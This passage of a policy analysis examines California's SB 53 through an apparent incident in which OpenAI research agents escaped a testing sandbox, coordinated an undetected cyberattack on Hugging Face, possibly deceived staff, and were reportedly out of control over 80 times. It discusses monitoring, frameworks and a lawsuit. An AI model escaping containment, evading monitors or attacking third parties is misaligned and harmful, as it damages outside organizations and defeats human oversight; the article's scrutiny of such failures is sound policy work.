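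The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is narrower than KQED reported. KQED said the act expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed that test to bring out hacking in a sandbox, not deception of its own staff or an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena also think this condition was arguably met.

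The last and hardest condition was that the incident had to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered the attack too far removed from a catastrophe, since it injured nobody and did limited financial damage. One could reply that hundreds of agents had coordinated a cyberattack that their developer didn't notice, and that the same behavior directed at a hospital network or power grid could be disastrous. But the act leaves the first decision to the developer, who could honestly disagree.

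California's officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10, before METR published its findings, that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't intended to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is true, but this incident was hardly routine.

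Arnold and Llerena point out a circular problem in the law. Officials may need detailed information to decide whether an incident involved deception or increased a catastrophic risk, but reports are supposed to provide that information. Suppose a developer finds strange messages between agents and spends six weeks deciding whether they amount to deception. The state might learn of the messages only if the developer decides they do. A duty to report any unexpected escape from a sandbox would avoid this problem, and a short initial notice would take little work.

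A compulsory report would have revealed less than OpenAI's voluntary account, because SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The public wouldn't have seen the report. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, and none of these incidents triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

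Senator Wiener believes that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack, and he may be right. Under that bill, a model's unrequested autonomous behavior or a critical failure of technical controls was a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, provided it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Because of that condition, OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument under SB 1047 as under SB 53.

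### Did OpenAI's framework cover the test?

SB 53's duty to write and follow a framework fits the attack better, because the ten subjects a framework must cover include risks from a developer's own use of its models and the review of safeguards before extensive internal use. OpenAI therefore couldn't treat internal use as outside the law just because it hadn't released the research model.

Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what it had promised. Its April 2025 framework, the version in dispute in February, required safeguards against misalignment when the company deployed a model with High hacking ability internally on a large scale. OpenAI could argue that a test in a sandbox isn't a deployment. But a run involving more than a thousand agents is large, and the framework was meant to protect OpenAI from models that could defeat "sandboxing or monitoring services".

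The way OpenAI read its framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute might not help it here. On that reading, the safeguards apply when a model combines High hacking ability with long-range autonomy. The framework gives a cyberattack without human direction as an example of what such a model could do, and in July agents carried one out over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI could reply that only the attack showed it how autonomous the models were. That reply would be weaker if the agents' behavior in May should have alerted it.

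The framework set a stricter rule for "Critical" hacking ability. A model would reach that level if, for example, it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified suitable safeguards. It isn't publicly known whether the research model had reached this level before the test, or whether OpenAI had checked.

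The framework also sets a higher threshold for harm than the statute. It counts harm as "severe" only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, while SB 53's threshold is more than 50 people or $1 billion. An attack that injured 500 people would be a catastrophe under the act but would fall below the framework's threshold. OpenAI did add that its safety measures address many smaller harms. But if it relied on this document alone to comply with SB 53, the attorney general could ask where it had described its approach to the harms in between.

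Outside investigators couldn't settle these questions because of the terms they had accepted. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how effectively it had responded. Their public report described much of what the agents did, but it couldn't show whether the company had followed its framework.

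This shows how a developer can satisfy an item on outside assessment without letting anyone assess the most important question. OpenAI may have chosen the limits for other reasons, such as getting results quickly or protecting its security. But a regulator that only counted outside assessments would count this one, and an auditor checking compliance would have needed access to the matters that the investigators left out.

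Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". That is a fair summary of the public evidence, since nobody outside the companies can say how often they follow their frameworks.

### California sues OpenAI

Before anyone had answered those questions, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and officials from other states sent OpenAI a letter about the attack on August 4, alleging that the company had failed to confirm that its sandbox was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI's best reply is that the agents used a flaw nobody knew about. That reply is stronger for the first escape than for what followed, because the company had already had trouble with the same internal service.

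On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleged that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes several further allegations:

- OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources.
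- It assured the public that it tested models under strict control, but failed to comply with its own internal policies.
- It told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

A court hasn't ruled on any of this.

The complaint's caption cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because California's unfair competition law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and lets a plaintiff rely on a violation of another statute. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies could support a claim based on SB 53 if those policies were part of its framework. It could equally support a claim that the company misled customers, which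 wouldn't require SB 53.

Bonta is using older laws to ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Under SB 53's penalty clause, he could have sought only fines and would have had to prove that OpenAI broke a specific promise or duty. In a public nuisance claim, the question is broader: whether the company unreasonably endangered the public.

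The lawsuit is therefore early evidence that SB 53 works as a minimum standard. The state's emergency officials had decided that the attack fell below the reporting threshold, but the attorney general sued anyway under laws that apply to every business. SB 53's savings clause allows for such a suit. If a court dismissed the case because OpenAI had complied with SB 53, the list would look more like a safe harbor, but the act's text gives little support for that result.

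OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working with the attorney general. His first point resembles the argument that a company followed industry custom, which is not a complete defense even in a negligence case. His second point mostly concerns what OpenAI did after the attack.

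No private negligence suit over the attack appears to have become public, but people have sued OpenAI for negligence over other harms. In August 2025, for example, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued for negligence and defective design, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. At least eight states have also sued over harm from the chatbot. OpenAI says it has built protections to prevent such harm. These cases are about dangers to individual users that SB 53's list doesn't cover, so the frameworks will probably matter little in them.

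### What changed after the law took effect

OpenAI's monitoring of its own models shows why SB 53's effect is hard to measure. The company began monitoring internal use about five months before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so it started while SB 53 was still in the legislature or shortly afterwards. By February 2026 the system covered all internal use of its Codex programming tool with standard software, but it reviewed activity after it happened, so it couldn't stop an agent partway through an attack.

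The bigger change came after the attack on Hugging Face. In August OpenAI said a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached its Critical threshold for hacking, and paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger controls. OpenAI then extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, with a security team able to interrupt dangerous activity.

OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the safeguards it already used in its public products would have recognized the July attack as unsafe. It hadn't applied them to the test. Filters that stop a model from hacking would have spoiled the results, so OpenAI had a reason to turn them off. That reason didn't apply to a monitor that watched for agents leaving the sandbox. SB 53 had been in force for six months by then, but its heading on internal use hadn't been enough to get OpenAI to use such a monitor.

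Cost was probably a factor. OpenAI wrote that its new security measures took "substantial engineering work" and a meaningful amount of computing power, and caused great cost and delay to its research. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company then asked California to require monitoring during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier.

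The request could be sincere, but it would also suit OpenAI commercially, because a company that has paid for an expensive safeguard benefits if its competitors have to pay for it too. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could protect established developers from smaller ones and might be needed anyway. OpenAI's motive matters less when judging lists than the order of events. OpenAI adopted the costly safeguard after an accident and only then asked lawmakers to add it to the list.

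One company's conduct can't show how the others behave. OpenAI appears so often in this record partly because it disclosed so much, and a competitor that kept quiet might look better while being worse. KQED pointed out in July that a lack of reported escapes at other developers didn't mean none had happened. A stricter reporting rule would make the comparison fairer because it would no longer depend on which companies chose to disclose.

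The next official evidence will be limited. From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. The report may show whether any developer has reported an incident. But if the office keeps the view it took of the Hugging Face attack, the report could list no incidents even if dozens of escapes had occurred.
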